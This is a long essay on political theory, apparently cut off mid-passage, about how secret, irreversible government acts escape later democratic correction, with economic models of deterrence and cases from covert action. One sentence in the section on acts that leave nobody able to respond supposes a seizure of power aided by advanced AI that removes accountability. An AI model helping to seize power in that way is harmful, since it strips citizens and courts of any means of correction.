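# Irreversible Secret Decisions and the Limits of Democratic Correction After the Fact

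## Why democracy relies on being able to undo decisions

A democratic government can develop a weapon in secret, use it in war, and tell its citizens only after it has exploded, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in August 1945. Voters who object can then turn the president out at the next election, their representatives can hold hearings and cut budgets, and a later legislature can forbid a second use. None of this brings back the people the weapon killed or returns the world to a time when nobody had used such a weapon.

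Defenders of official secrecy argue that it delays democratic control but does not abolish it, and their argument is a good one in most cases. Governments need to hide some of what they do, but secrets tend to come out through leaks, committee investigations, opened archives or elections. Officials know this when they act, which gives them a reason to behave as though the public were watching. If they behave badly anyway, the public finds out late, judges them and puts the matter right. Judging, punishing and correcting officials once their actions come to light is usually called after-the-fact accountability.

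The doubtful part of the defence is "puts the matter right", because some secret acts cannot be put right. How much of the defence still holds in those cases depends partly on why democracies tolerate bad decisions at all.

### Mistakes that voters can repair

In *Democracy in America*, whose first volume appeared in 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the American republics prospered even though democracies make laws badly. He thought aristocracies were "infinitely more expert in the science of legislation" because they control their tempers, form long plans and wait for the right moment, while democratic laws were "almost always ineffective or inopportune". He gave two reasons for the Americans' success. Laws that come from the majority aim, however clumsily, at the welfare of the greater number, and the mistakes do not last. He wrote that the great advantage of the Americans lay in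 "being able to commit faults which they may afterward repair".

He limited this praise to communities that can bear the temporary effects of bad laws and "await, without destruction," the general drift of their legislation. Similarly, he argued that an elected official may be more likely than an aristocrat to misuse power but holds it for a shorter time, and that the ambitions of one corrupt official help to expose another.

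Tocqueville was comparing two forms of government, so it makes a difference which of his reasons hold in a given case. If nobody can repair the mistake, democracy keeps its good intentions and loses the thing that made up for its clumsiness. If the decision is also secret, even the good intentions are less certain. Majority laws serve the majority because the majority has a hand in making them, and people have no hand in a decision that they have never heard of. (Tocqueville was writing here about ordinary legislation, which is public and fairly slow. He was not discussing secret weapons.)

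Later political scientists built the time limit into the definition of democracy. Juan Linz, who studied how democracies break down, called democracy government *pro tempore*, or government for the time being, in which the losers of an election can put up with the winners because the voters will choose again in a few years. Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991 that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively". The political theorist Jannis Andrae (2017) quotes this line in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* ("Rationality, Democracy and Reversibility") and adds that it has content only if people can both change a decision and undo its consequences.

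In a 1984 essay on whether a majority vote is enough to make a policy legitimate, the German sociologist Claus Offe argued that majority rule requires decisions to be reversible. The losers of a vote must obey a policy they opposed, and they have a reason to do so if they may win next time and reverse it. If nobody can reverse the policy, winning next time is worth much less, and the vote also binds people who were too young to vote or not yet born. Offe's example was nuclear power, whose waste will shape the living conditions of later generations for thousands of years, much as a fact of nature would. He put military and armaments decisions in the same class.

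In the preface to *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* ("Challenges of Democracy"), the volume that reprints the essay, Offe (2003) argues more generally that political institutions come with a justification, and that their claim to bind people weakens when the assumptions in that justification turn out to be false. One such assumption is that the losers can come back and change things. As the economist Günther Chaloupek (2004) points out in a review of the book, Offe wanted to modify and supplement majority rule rather than give it up, for instance with federal procedures and more decentralised decisions.

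In *The Limits of Legitimation* (2006), Georg Vobruba builds on Offe's essay and offers the testable hypothesis that the more clearly an outvoted minority can expect a decision to be reversible, the more likely it is to accept it. He reports no test of this. His example is the European Union, where, he complains, governments treat a vote against further integration as provisional and a vote in favour as final. He would require qualified majorities for such basic questions and give members a right to leave.

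He also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel. A minority may accept a vote as the decision of a larger group it belongs to, or it may give in because resistance would achieve nothing. After an irreversible decision, these two responses look much alike from outside, so the absence of a revolt is poor evidence that the losers consented.

Offe and Vobruba had open decisions in mind, such as building a nuclear power station, where opponents can at least argue their case and vote, even if they lose. When a decision is secret, the people who would have objected cannot argue or vote against it, and they may well be the majority.

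### Repealing a law and undoing its effects

"Decided definitively" can mean two different things, and Andrae gives each its own term. *Revisability* is the legal power to repeal or change a decision. Legal systems provide it almost automatically through the old rule that a later law overrides an earlier one. Drafters have made deliberate exceptions. Article 79 of the German constitution shields certain principles from amendment, and several early American state constitutions declared some of their provisions "forever inviolate". *Reversibility* is the practical possibility of undoing what a decision brought about. Neither guarantees the other; for example, a parliament can validly repeal a law without undoing any of its effects.

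Suppose a parliament licenses nuclear reactors, and forty years later a new majority validly repeals the licence and closes them. The waste is still there, and somebody has to store it safely for roughly ten thousand years. This is *strict irreversibility*, meaning that no later decision can restore what was lost, at any cost.

Andrae explains the loss in terms of an option space, the set of courses open to a society when it faces a problem. A choice that people can reverse without loss leaves this set intact, and scientific progress may even enlarge it. A strictly irreversible choice removes some courses for good. For example, a society that forgoes nuclear power can still adopt it later, but one that has adopted it will always have nuclear waste, even if it switches to wind and solar. Over the long run, the reversible choice therefore leaves at least as many options open, even if the irreversible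 one brings cheaper electricity at first. This reasoning assumes that the chance to act later remains, which is usually true for electricity but may not be in a war.

The more common case is *de facto irreversibility*, where undoing a decision is possible in principle but too burdensome for anyone to do. Andrae's examples include currency reforms. A country can bring back its old money, but it would have to redenominate its debts and contracts and live through the panic, so governments keep the new money even when many citizens regret the change. In 2012 the president of the European Central Bank called the euro irreversible.

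Andrae counts the costs of reversing a decision as prohibitive only when a whole society is unwilling to bear them, even though it would prefer the alternative. The Germans paid more than 100 million euros to remove the Palace of the Republic, the parliament building of communist East Germany, so Andrae counts the decision to build it as reversible. The restoration does not have to be exact either. A city that demolishes a historic railway station and later rebuilds it faithfully recovers nearly everything it valued. Wars are at the irreversible end of the scale because people die in them.

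These terms make it easier to locate the difficulty in the defence of secrecy. Elections change who governs, repeal changes the law, and court judgments and impeachments settle who is guilty and who stays in office. These are all legal and political remedies, and democracies have plenty of revisability of that kind. Whether they can also undo a decision's effects in the world depends on what the officials did. Even a valid and wise ban on any second use of a weapon does not undo the first use.

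### Consent to what nobody has been told

Secrecy creates a further problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1999 as a dilemma of accountability. Citizens can hold officials to account only for what they know about, but some policies that citizens themselves would want need secrecy. Dorota Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, quotes Thompson as saying that such policies, if made public, "could not be carried out as effectively or at all". Officials cannot escape the dilemma by asking permission first, because asking voters to approve a secret plan would reveal it. Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

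Governments have a real need for secrecy, and not only about weapons. Mokrosinska collects the cases that defenders of secrecy rely on. An enemy who knows where troops are can attack them. A finance ministry that announces a devaluation in advance defeats its purpose, and police who reveal where they will place undercover agents cannot infiltrate their targets. Research on the European Council of Ministers and on Swiss parliamentary debates suggests that privacy also helps politicians speak frankly and reach compromises. Mokrosinska accepts that necessity may sometimes justify a secret act, but she denies that it makes the act democratically legitimate, partly because secrecy also prevents public debate about whether the act is really necessary.

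The legal scholar David Pozen (2010) offers a better democratic defence of secrecy in *Deep Secrecy*, based on spreading consent over time. At Time One, the people openly decide what kinds of things officials may hide and under what rules. At Time Two, officials act in secret within those rules. At Time Three, the people learn what happened and evaluate it. If the officials kept faithfully to the authority they were given, and the later review really takes place, Pozen thinks it fair to call the arrangement a victory for democracy and more than a concession to practical need. This is probably the strongest form of the argument that secrecy is tolerable because officials are held accountable later.

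An irreversible act at Time Two does not cancel either of these, but it limits what the later one can achieve. The people can still evaluate the act and change the rules for the future, but they cannot get back what it destroyed. A defender may reply that the people accepted this risk at Time One, when they agreed that officials could keep secrets. That reply is sometimes fair, depending on how much the public could have guessed about what it was authorising.

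Pozen uses a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988 for disputes between private parties. With a *shallow secret*, outsiders know that someone is withholding something, but not what. Americans know, for example, that their government has undercover agents abroad and hides their names. With a *deep secret*, outsiders do not suspect that there is anything to know. Scheppele treated the two as separate categories, but Pozen treats them as the ends of a scale. He judges the depth of a state secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they learn it.

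His running example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. The kind of people who know about the plot matters as much as the number. A few Justice Department lawyers who hear of it may object that assassination is illegal and try to have it called off, while telling a dozen more intelligence officers changes little, since they share the same training and habit of silence.

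Timing is the measure of a secret's depth that matters most for irreversible acts. Pozen would call the plot a deep secret even if the whole public learned of it immediately after the killing, because outsiders could no longer influence it. A one-hour delay in disclosure can damage democratic control as much as a thirty-year delay if the act happens within that hour. Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret. In the Second World War everyone expected new weapons but hardly anyone expected an atomic one, so Pozen treats the bomb programme as a borderline case.

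For deep secrets, Pozen argues, the defence from consent fails. An official who has told almost nobody has no good way of knowing that the public would approve. And voters who authorise a small, like-minded group to do things that others cannot learn about, check or influence are giving up self-rule on that matter, not delegating a task. Pozen grants that deep secrecy can work, since the assassination would run more smoothly if no outsider had any reason to look. But surprise is most valuable for acts of this kind, single strikes that the other side must not see coming, and these are often hard to reverse. If so, many of the secrets with the weakest claim to prior consent will also be among the hardest to correct afterwards.

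### A matter of degree

The obvious objection to requiring reversibility is that every decision has effects nobody can undo. If a council closes a school for two years, reopening it does not give the children back their two years there. If democracy required full reversibility, no democracy would ever have governed legitimately. The jurist Hofmann, whom Andrae quotes, therefore argues that revisability can sensibly mean only the chance to change course later and decide the question afresh. On this reading, voters who learn of a weapon after its first use still have everything they are entitled to in a democracy.

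The objection succeeds against any absolute rule. Even Andrae's own cases are not sharply distinct. Scientists may one day revive an extinct species, which would show that a loss that looked strictly irreversible was only very expensive to reverse. The question therefore has to be one of degree. The answer depends on how much a later decision could restore, how expensive that would be, how much is at stake, and who is left able to respond. The last factor is easy to overlook, although Tocqueville's condition that the community must be able to wait "without destruction" already included it.

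When a state executes an innocent prisoner, it cannot undo the death, but the courts, the press and the voters can still clear the prisoner's name, compensate the family and abolish the death penalty. A war launched in secret may kill a hundred thousand people. The electorate whose government launched it will usually survive to pass judgment, though many of those who bore the consequences lived elsewhere and never had a vote. An act that leaves one group holding power that no later election can take away might kill nobody, but it removes even Hofmann's minimum, the chance of a future change of course. Somebody who holds the narrowest view of what democracy needs therefore still has reason to treat such an act as a special case.

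Irreversibility can also support the case for secrecy, because failing to act can be irreversible too. A state that loses a war because its plans leaked may have no parliament left to hold an inquiry, which is the core of what Mokrosinska calls the argument from political survival. Officials who wait for a public debate may lose the chance to prevent an attack. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to prefer delay or openness, but it does mean that neither side can count on someone fixing the error later. Defenders of secrecy then have to base their case on the other effects of exposure, such as punishment, and on the fear of it beforehand.

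## What accountability can still do once an act cannot be undone

When a secret act comes to light, a democracy can try to repair the harm, remove the officials responsible and learn how to prevent similar acts. If it does these things reliably, it may also deter other officials from attempting them. One scandal often produces all four results, so people tend to speak of accountability as a single thing. For example, a minister who diverts public money may have to repay it and resign, and the case may lead to a new auditing rule and discourage colleagues from doing the same.

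When an act is irreversible, accountability can repair little. Removal, learning and deterrence are still possible, but each depends on different conditions. Deterrence matters most because it alone can prevent the act.

### Repair, removal and learning

A government can repair a harm only if what was lost can still be restored and someone is left to receive it. After a strictly irreversible act, it can offer only substitutes such as compensation, and the money comes from taxpayers, not from the official who gave the order.

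Removal requires an official who still holds office, or wants it back, and somebody with the power to dismiss them. It remains possible even when the act cannot be undone. A defence minister who secretly started a war can lose the post when the truth comes out, which prevents that minister from starting another. How much this protects the public depends on whether someone else in the post would have acted differently under the same pressure. If any successor would have done the same, the dismissal mainly serves as a warning to others.

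The lessons of an inquiry are useful only if the same decision, or a similar one, comes up again. Suppose an inquiry finds a fault in how an agency makes a decision, and the resulting reform prevents a harm of size h with probability r each time the decision recurs. If it recurs n times, the expected harm prevented is n × r × h. For recurring abuses, such as unlawful surveillance or the mistreatment of prisoners, n is large, and an inquiry that does nothing for the first victims may spare hundreds of later ones. For a decision that a country faces once, n is zero. Few decisions are unique in every respect, so a lesson may carry over to a similar one, but the more unusual the original decision was, the less carries over.

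The lesson also has to come early enough to affect later decisions. An agency that makes such a decision every two years and hides each one for ten will have made at least four more before outsiders can learn from the first. Officials also have to be willing to learn. After the US Senate's intelligence committee published its report on CIA torture in December 2014, the political scientist Michael Colaresi wrote that CIA officials and President Obama "seem bent on missing the relevant lessons". The Monkey Cage's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) took up his remark in arguing that reform had to come from Congress.

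### What it takes to deter an official

Suppose an official expects to gain B from a secret act. B covers anything the official values, including the safety of the country. The official thinks the act will come out with probability p, after an exposure lag of t years, and will then bring a sanction S. People usually give a distant loss less weight than an immediate one. If the yearly discount d is 0.8, a loss one year away weighs 80 per cent as much as the same loss today. The prospect of exposure then deters the official only if

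p × d^t × S > B

If the sanction is 100, the chance of exposure is even and d is 0.8, the expected sanction is 40 when exposure would come after one year, about 5 after ten years and about 0.6 after twenty. An official who stands to gain 10 can therefore ignore the threat if the secret will hold for a little over seven years.

Raising the penalty does not help much, because deterrence grows in proportion to the penalty but shrinks exponentially with the lag. Doubling the sanction to 200, or making exposure certain, would deter the same official across a lag about three years longer. A twenty-year lag would require a sanction of about 1,700.

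A discount of 0.8 is steep. It can stand for plain impatience, but also for the chance that the official will be dead or too ill to stand trial when the truth comes out. The result depends heavily on it:

| Years until exposure | Expected sanction, d = 0.8 | Expected sanction, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 29.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 17.9 |

The defender's best point is that the inequality does not depend on whether the act can be undone. Deterrence works through what an official believes before acting. An official who expects to go to prison for starting an illegal war has a reason not to start it, even though the prison sentence will bring nobody back to life.

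A defender of after-the-fact accountability can add that leaders rarely act alone, and that their subordinates usually have different gains and risks to weigh. A president may see an enormous gain in a secret strike. The thirty-year-old officer who has to carry it out may gain almost nothing, and the strike could come to light at any point in the officer's remaining career. An expected penalty too small to deter the president can still be enough to make the officer hesitate, ask for written orders or refuse. An act that needs many willing people is therefore easier to deter than one that needs few.

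But deterrence will sometimes fail, and the failures matter more when the act is irreversible. Suppose the threat of exposure stops 95 of every 100 officials who are tempted. The courts can recover some of the money if the other five embezzle it, but nobody can undo the harm if they start wars. Deterrence therefore has to be more reliable against irreversible acts, because repair cannot make up for its failures.

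The size of S is also uncertain, because the public may not mind secrecy very much. The political scientist Myrick ran three survey experiments on covert action that held the circumstances and outcome of a conflict constant and varied only whether the government had kept its involvement secret from Americans. She found only a limited public preference for openness. If voters judge mainly by results, an official who expects success has little reason to fear exposure, and one who expects failure would probably not act anyway. The threat of exposure would therefore fail to deter officials who are wrongly confident of success.

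### The last term

Voters ordinarily punish an elected leader by voting them out, and economists have worked out how much that threat restrains politicians. In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) assumed that politicians act in their own interest. On top of their salary, they can collect what he called political income, for example by overpaying contractors who repay them with campaign money or a later job. A bigger budget yields more of this income, so politicians want to spend more than voters do.

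The voters respond with a ceiling, re-electing an incumbent who stays below it and dismissing one who does not. The incumbent can take everything now and leave, or hold back and stay. Write M for the most political income a term can yield and m for the amount possible under the ceiling. Let W be the official salary, w the pay in an ordinary job and τ the length of a term in years. Holding back pays if

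M − m < d^τ × (M + W − w)

The left side is what the politician gives up now, and the right side is the discounted gain from serving another term instead of returning to ordinary work. With d at 0.8 and four-year terms, d^τ is about 0.41, so voters can get a politician to forgo at most 41 per cent of the extra that an unrestrained term would pay over an ordinary job. With six-year terms, the limit is about 26 per cent. Barro concluded that elections only partly control politicians, even when many rivals want the job.

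A politician who is about to retire has no next term, so the right side drops to zero. Barro wrote that the threat of losing an election is "of no concern" to such a person, who does as they please. He mentioned two remedies. The state could make a pension conditional on good conduct in the final term, an idea he took from Gary Becker and George Stigler's work on law enforcement, and a political party could reward good conduct with a later appointment.

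Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, pointed out that a known last term also removes the incentive to behave in earlier terms. Voters have no reason to re-elect a politician into the last term. Expecting this, the politician has no reason to behave in the term before, and so on back to the first. Ferejohn avoided the problem by assuming that there is no known last term. He suggested thinking of the competitors as parties, which can last indefinitely and have to discipline their own retiring members.

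This also bears on secrecy, which neither model was meant to cover. Deterrence depends on whether exposure will come while the official still has something to lose at an election. If a secret is likely to hold for fifteen years, a first-term president has as little to fear from voters over that act as one about to retire.

The party Ferejohn describes could help, since it will still be contesting elections when the truth comes out and voters may punish it for what a former leader did. But a party can restrain its leader only if somebody in it knows about the plan. If the plan is a deep secret, the colleagues who would later face those voters have no chance to object. A pension that the state can withdraw decades later would give even a leader who told no colleagues a reason for restraint, though few leaders would weigh it heavily against what they took to be a national emergency.

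Unlike Barro's model, Ferejohn's assumes that voters see results but not what officials do. In each term the incumbent observes how favourable the circumstances are (θ), then chooses a level of effort (a). The voter sees only the product, a × θ, and re-elects the incumbent if it reaches a target K. The incumbent prefers to avoid effort, so he does just enough to reach the target, or nothing if circumstances make it too hard. The greater officials' information advantage over voters, the more they can get away with. Ferejohn also found that a divided electorate loses much of its control, because an incumbent can play groups off against each other unless they all judge by a common measure of performance. An official whose secret act harmed only a small group could therefore stay in office even after it was exposed.

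*Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023) corrects a mistake in Ferejohn's solution. Voters do better if they start with a demanding target and relax it over time than if they keep the same target in every term, which Ferejohn had concluded was best. The prospect of easier terms later makes the office more worth keeping, so the incumbent works harder early on. In the paper's worked example, the incumbent's chance of re-election starts at 50 per cent and rises towards about 68 per cent. So even under the best rule, voters reward good conduct now with office later, and that reward has no value to an official who will be gone before voters find out what was done.

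Their analysis also supports the defender on one point. Voters who dismiss an incumbent cannot change the term that has just ended, whether or not it did permanent damage. In the model, this does not weaken the threat of dismissal, because all politicians are alike and voters lose nothing by carrying it out. In real politics, voters might lose something, because a leader who has secretly started a war may be the person best placed to finish it.

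A last term can also have benefits. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that the wish for re-election can lead even public-spirited politicians to avoid necessary but unpopular decisions. A politician who no longer faces an election may make them. This is a fair argument for not fearing every lame duck, but it requires trusting the official's character, which accountability was meant to make unnecessary.

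### When the harm is larger than any penalty

The economics of accidents deals with a similar problem. A society can control a dangerous activity through liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, or through safety rules that apply beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

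He had worked out most of this formally the year before, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm decides how much to spend on care, which lowers the chance of an accident. If an accident happens, it does harm h. The firm owns assets y, and victims sue with probability q. Society would like the firm to weigh the cost of care against the whole of h. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, and it loses nothing if nobody sues, so it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were

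q × min(h, y)

Suppose a plant could cause 1,000 million euros of damage, its owner has only 50 million, and victims would sue one time in five. The owner's expected liability is 10 million, or 1 per cent of the possible damage, so the owner takes only the care that a harm of 10 million would justify. If the possible damage rises to 10,000 million, the owner takes no more care.

An official is in much the same position, where y is everything one person can lose. A court cannot make the sentence for a hundred thousand deaths a hundred thousand times longer than the sentence for one. An official who already faces the maximum penalty for a small illegal strike faces no further penalty for ordering a large one. If the act is also likely to stay hidden, q is small, so a large secret act meets both conditions under which later penalties fail.

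Shavell shows that safety rules do better than liability when either a firm's chance of being sued or its assets are low enough. In most cases he would use both, because the threat of a lawsuit gets the more dangerous firms to take more care than the rule requires. But if either the chance of a lawsuit or the firm's assets are very low, that threat adds nothing to the rule.

Liability does have an advantage in the model that defenders of executive discretion can use. A firm knows how dangerous its own plant is, while the regulator knows only the average and has to set one standard for everyone, so some firms take too much care and others too little. Similarly, officials in an emergency know things that a legislature writing rules years earlier could not have known.

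How far this goes depends on what the officials know. Shavell extends the model to firms that underestimate a risk the regulator understands better, and liability then leads them to take even less care. A small group that hears only from people who agree with it could easily make the same mistake. The analogy is limited because Shavell's firms have accidents, while officials often act on purpose. An official who intends the harm, or accepts it for the sake of something else, will not respond to liability as a careless factory owner would, although there is a limit to what either can lose.

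### Reputation and legacy

Defenders of later accountability can fairly reply that leaders care about more than losing office, losing money or going to prison. Many also want the respect of their colleagues, their families and eventually the historians who will read their papers. A president who will never face another election may still dread being remembered for an unnecessary war.

In the formula, this motive raises S and brings d close to 1. With d at 0.95, the expected sanction after twenty years is still about 18, or thirty times the figure for an impatient official. The motive also changes a leader's incentives in the last term in office, since a leader who faces no more elections may think about little besides reputation. If most leaders cared this much about reputation, even slow exposure would restrain them.

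The prospect of future blame may not restrain leaders if that blame is too distant. Andrae quotes Offe's observation that the living can meet their great-grandchildren at most, and can feel wholly untouched by the sanctions and moral blame of people born after that. But Offe was writing about solidarity between generations, where the lags are longer than those of most state secrets. A fifty-year-old leader whose files will open in thirty years has a good chance of living to hear the public's judgment.

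The more serious difficulty is that a wish to leave a mark can favour irreversible acts. A successor can repeal an ordinary law within months, and few people remember the minister who passed it, so a leader who wants to be remembered has to change something that successors cannot change back. Andrae cites a 1989 analysis by the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson of how governments use their decisions to constrain successors with other preferences. Its contemporary examples included Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments. Both were largely public, and their supporters saw them as good policy, but they show that permanence can be part of what a government wants from a decision, in which case it belongs in B.

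The legacy motive also depends on how the official expects history to judge. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that historians will praise a secret strike, worth +100, and a 30 per cent chance that they will condemn it, worth −100. The expected value is +40, so the leader has reason to welcome exposure, and the more weight they give the future, the more inclined they are to act. Concern for reputation should therefore work best at restraining officials from acts they would themselves be ashamed of, such as taking bribes or covering up a blunder. It will do little to restrain someone who sincerely believes they are saving the country.

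### Do leaders act as though exposure matters?

Some researchers have tested whether the prospect of exposure restrains leaders, mostly with records of American covert action during the Cold War. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, used declassified records of US military and electoral interventions intended to subvert foreign governments. They reasoned that a secret operation is more likely to be exposed in a country with dense communications networks. Leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives when the target country had such networks, and the result held for five measures of them.

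So leaders do pay attention to p, but it is less clear that they were thinking of voters. Exposure also warns the target and may provoke a rival power, and even a dictator planning a coup abroad would worry about both. The comparison is also between covert action and all other options, so some of these leaders may have intervened openly instead.

Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, address democratic accountability more directly. They counted floor speeches in Congress to measure its attention to intelligence and covert action, and found fewer covert attempts to change foreign regimes when attention was higher. The timing suggests that formal rules were not the main cause. Covert interventions peaked in the 1950s and 1960s and fell sharply before Congress reformed its oversight in 1973–75. They rose again under Ronald Reagan, when many of the new oversight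 rules were still in force.

Nedal and Schramm argue that attention is itself dangerous to a covert operation, because a speech, a hearing or a leak can wreck it while it is under way. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, attention from Congress constrained presidents even though many legislators supported the operation. This supports accountability during an operation more than accountability years later. Presidents were responding to people who were watching at the time, which is different from fearing an archive that will open in thirty years. Legislators can only apply this pressure if they suspect that an operation exists.

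Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, makes the most ambitious case for later oversight. He argued that democracies can avoid the security problems that sceptics predict if they have a free press, strong legislative oversight and freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, because people will tolerate secrecy now if they can count on disclosure later. According to *Democracy Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, a research note on secret military mobilisations, his 2014 book found that such democracies spend more on their armed forces, have more public support for military action and do better in international crises. The note adds that there was still no empirical support for the intermediate step in the argument, that these democracies can conduct foreign policy with more secrecy.

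A government that wins more of its crises does not necessarily commit fewer abuses. Nedal and Schramm report that Colaresi thinks even fairly strong oversight may be unable to deter abuses, because executives learn how to avoid exposure. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025) describes one way they can do this, using the CIA operation in Guatemala in 1954 as an example. A government takes a public action that achieves little while running an effective covert operation to remove a foreign leader. When the leader falls, the public action offers an innocent explanation. A government that fears exposure can reduce the risk by giving up the act or by hiding it better, and hiding it often requires less sacrifice.

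The studies provide decent evidence that leaders hold back when they expect exposure soon and someone is already paying attention. They provide much less evidence about secrets that leaders expect to keep until they retire, where the formula gives the weakest deterrence. How much the threat of exposure deters leaders therefore depends in large part on how long secrets actually last.

### Acts that leave nobody able to respond

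All of this assumes that voters, courts and reporters are still there when the truth comes out. Barro makes this explicit by assuming that the incumbent has no control over how often elections take place or who may stand in them. Most irreversible acts, even a secretly launched war, leave voters, courts and reporters in place, so the officials responsible still have to answer to them.

A successful coup does not leave in place the institutions that could hold its leaders to account, and neither would a seizure of power with the help of advanced AI. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without it. By July the government had banned every other party. The next free national election took place in 1949, only in the western part of the country, after foreign armies had removed the regime. Parliament passed the act in a public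 vote, under heavy intimidation, so this is not a case of a secret decision, but it shows how a government can make itself unaccountable by removing the people who could have held it to account.

This weakens deterrence drastically, because the sanction S now applies only if the attempt fails. If the plotters put their chance of success at 80 per cent, the expected sanction is only 20 out of 100, even if exposure is certain. Once they have started, the threat of punishment gives them a reason to continue, since the surest way to avoid prison is to succeed. Concern for reputation does not deter them much either, because a regime that controls the schools and the archives can write its own history for a long time.

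Many acts fall in between. An official may leave elections alone but destroy the files a court would need, or pack the court that would hear the case. A government may let newspapers publish but use secret surveillance to find out who talks to them. Each lowers p or S for everything the same officials do afterwards, so a modest abuse like these can do more lasting damage than a larger one that leaves elections, courts and the press intact.

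Many countries have long punished attempted treason and conspiracy against the state as severely as almost any other crime, because if a plot succeeds, there may be no court left to try the plotters.

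## How acting first makes a decision harder to reverse

Officials who act without permission usually leave the legislature, the courts and the voters in place, but change the options available to them. If a president asks for permission before sending an army abroad, legislators choose between war and peace. Once the army is abroad and under fire, they must choose between fighting on and pulling out, because they can no longer keep the country out of the war. Such an act is a *fait accompli*, completed before those entitled to object can respond.

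Even a decision that can be undone may become irreversible in practice. For example, a president can usually bring an army home, but withdrawal tends to become harder while the army is away, even if legislators could easily have refused to send it at the start.

### Why objectors end up with the harder task

Suppose most legislators value staying at peace at 100, fighting a certain war at 70, and starting that war and then withdrawing at 40. They would refuse if the president asked them to approve the war beforehand, but agree if he asked once the fighting had begun, even though their opinion of the war had not changed. The same thing happens whenever people would rather never have started something, but prefer carrying on to trying to undo it. If nobody can undo the act, people's approval afterward is poor evidence of what they would have chosen beforehand.

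Part of the shift is legal. A legislature that cannot agree leaves the status quo in place, and the president's act changes the status quo from peace to war. Members who are undecided or afraid of a recorded vote therefore hold him back before he acts but help him continue the war afterwards.

Spending the money first also makes a decision harder to reverse. In 1907 Theodore Roosevelt decided to send the American battle fleet to the Pacific, and the chairman of the Senate's naval committee threatened to withhold the funds. Roosevelt replied that he had enough money to get the ships there, and that they would stay if Congress did not pay to bring them back. Congress paid. The pressure is stronger when soldiers are in danger, because a legislator who refuses supplies seems to be abandoning them.

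Outsiders also come to rely on the new situation. Allies join in, companies sign contracts, and local people who side with the intervening army may be killed if it leaves. They had no part in the original decision, but they have good reasons to oppose reversing it.

Courts are usually too slow to help, and often unwilling. Eleven members of Congress sued Ronald Reagan over the October 1983 invasion of Grenada, but in 1985 an appeals court dismissed the case as moot because the invasion was over. Lawsuits over longer wars face other barriers, which the legal scholar Scott Anderson (2026) describes in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. American judges often treat war as a political question for the president and Congress, and they hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. They have dismissed earlier suits to enforce the sixty-day limit on unauthorised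 wars without deciding whether the president had broken the law. Most have suggested that they might intervene if Congress as a body clearly opposed the president.

Public opinion also often moves towards the president, at least for a while. In April 1961 a secret American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs ended in public disaster, and John F. Kennedy's approval in Gallup's polls then rose to 83 per cent. But presidents cannot count on such a rally. Four months into the war with Iran that began in February 2026, only one American in four thought it had been worth the cost, according to a poll cited in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026).

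### What a president or a state gains by moving first

Moe and Howell (1999) argue in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* that modern American presidents owe much of their power to their ability to act alone, which the Constitution never clearly grants. A president can change policy quickly and without notice. If members of Congress then cannot agree on a response, the president wins by default. Even if they do respond, it may take years, and the president may still get much of what he wanted.

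Their model places policies along a line. Suppose, for illustration, that current policy is at 20, the median member of Congress wants 40 and the president wants 90. Congress needs two thirds to override a veto, and the member whose vote would complete the two thirds, known as the veto pivot, wants 60. If Congress moves first, it passes a law at 40, and the president signs it because he prefers 40 to 20. If the president moves first, he can set policy at 60, which is 20 points closer to what he wants than the law Congress would have passed. The majority would like to move policy back to 40, but the president would veto that, and the pivot, who already has the policy he or she wants, would not vote to override.

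The president cannot safely go all the way to 90, because the pivot would then prefer 40, which is closer to 60, and would help to override him. Moe and Howell therefore expect presidents to act with some moderation. But this restraint works only because Congress can move policy back. If an act cannot be undone, the pivot's opposition does not matter, and a president can go to 90 with nothing to fear except punishment. The theory is mainly about executive orders, which a later law can cancel, so it probably understates the advantage of moving first when the act is irreversible.

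It also treats Congress as better organised than it is, as Moe and Howell acknowledge. Hundreds of members each answer to their own district, and few voters reward a member for defending the powers of Congress as a whole. A bill to reverse the president has to get through committees and both chambers, while he needs to stop it only once. When they wrote, Congress had overridden about 7 per cent of vetoes. They predict that Congress will do nothing on most issues, although a president who goes too far may hurt the rest of his agenda.

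States use the same method on each other. In a 2017 article, the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand territory over. His later book, *Taking Territory*, finds that the pattern has changed since 1945. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states attempting conquest used to start a war and then try to occupy large territories, but now they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

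If a government refuses to give in to a threat, the other side must decide whether to fight. Once the other side has seized a small piece of land, the government that lost it must make that decision, and the land is often worth less than a war. Some governments fight anyway, as Britain did after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982. Britain retook the islands ten weeks later, in a war that killed about 900 people across both sides. Altman's count also cannot show how much seizing land first helps a government keep it, since governments presumably seize what they expect to keep.

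### Polk's war with Mexico

President James Polk wanted California and a Texas border along the Rio Grande. Mexico had never accepted the American annexation of Texas, and it also denied that Texas extended beyond the Nueces River, further north. In January 1846, without asking Congress, Polk ordered General Zachary Taylor to move his troops into the disputed land between the two rivers. On 25 April, Mexican cavalry attacked an American patrol there and killed or wounded about sixteen men.

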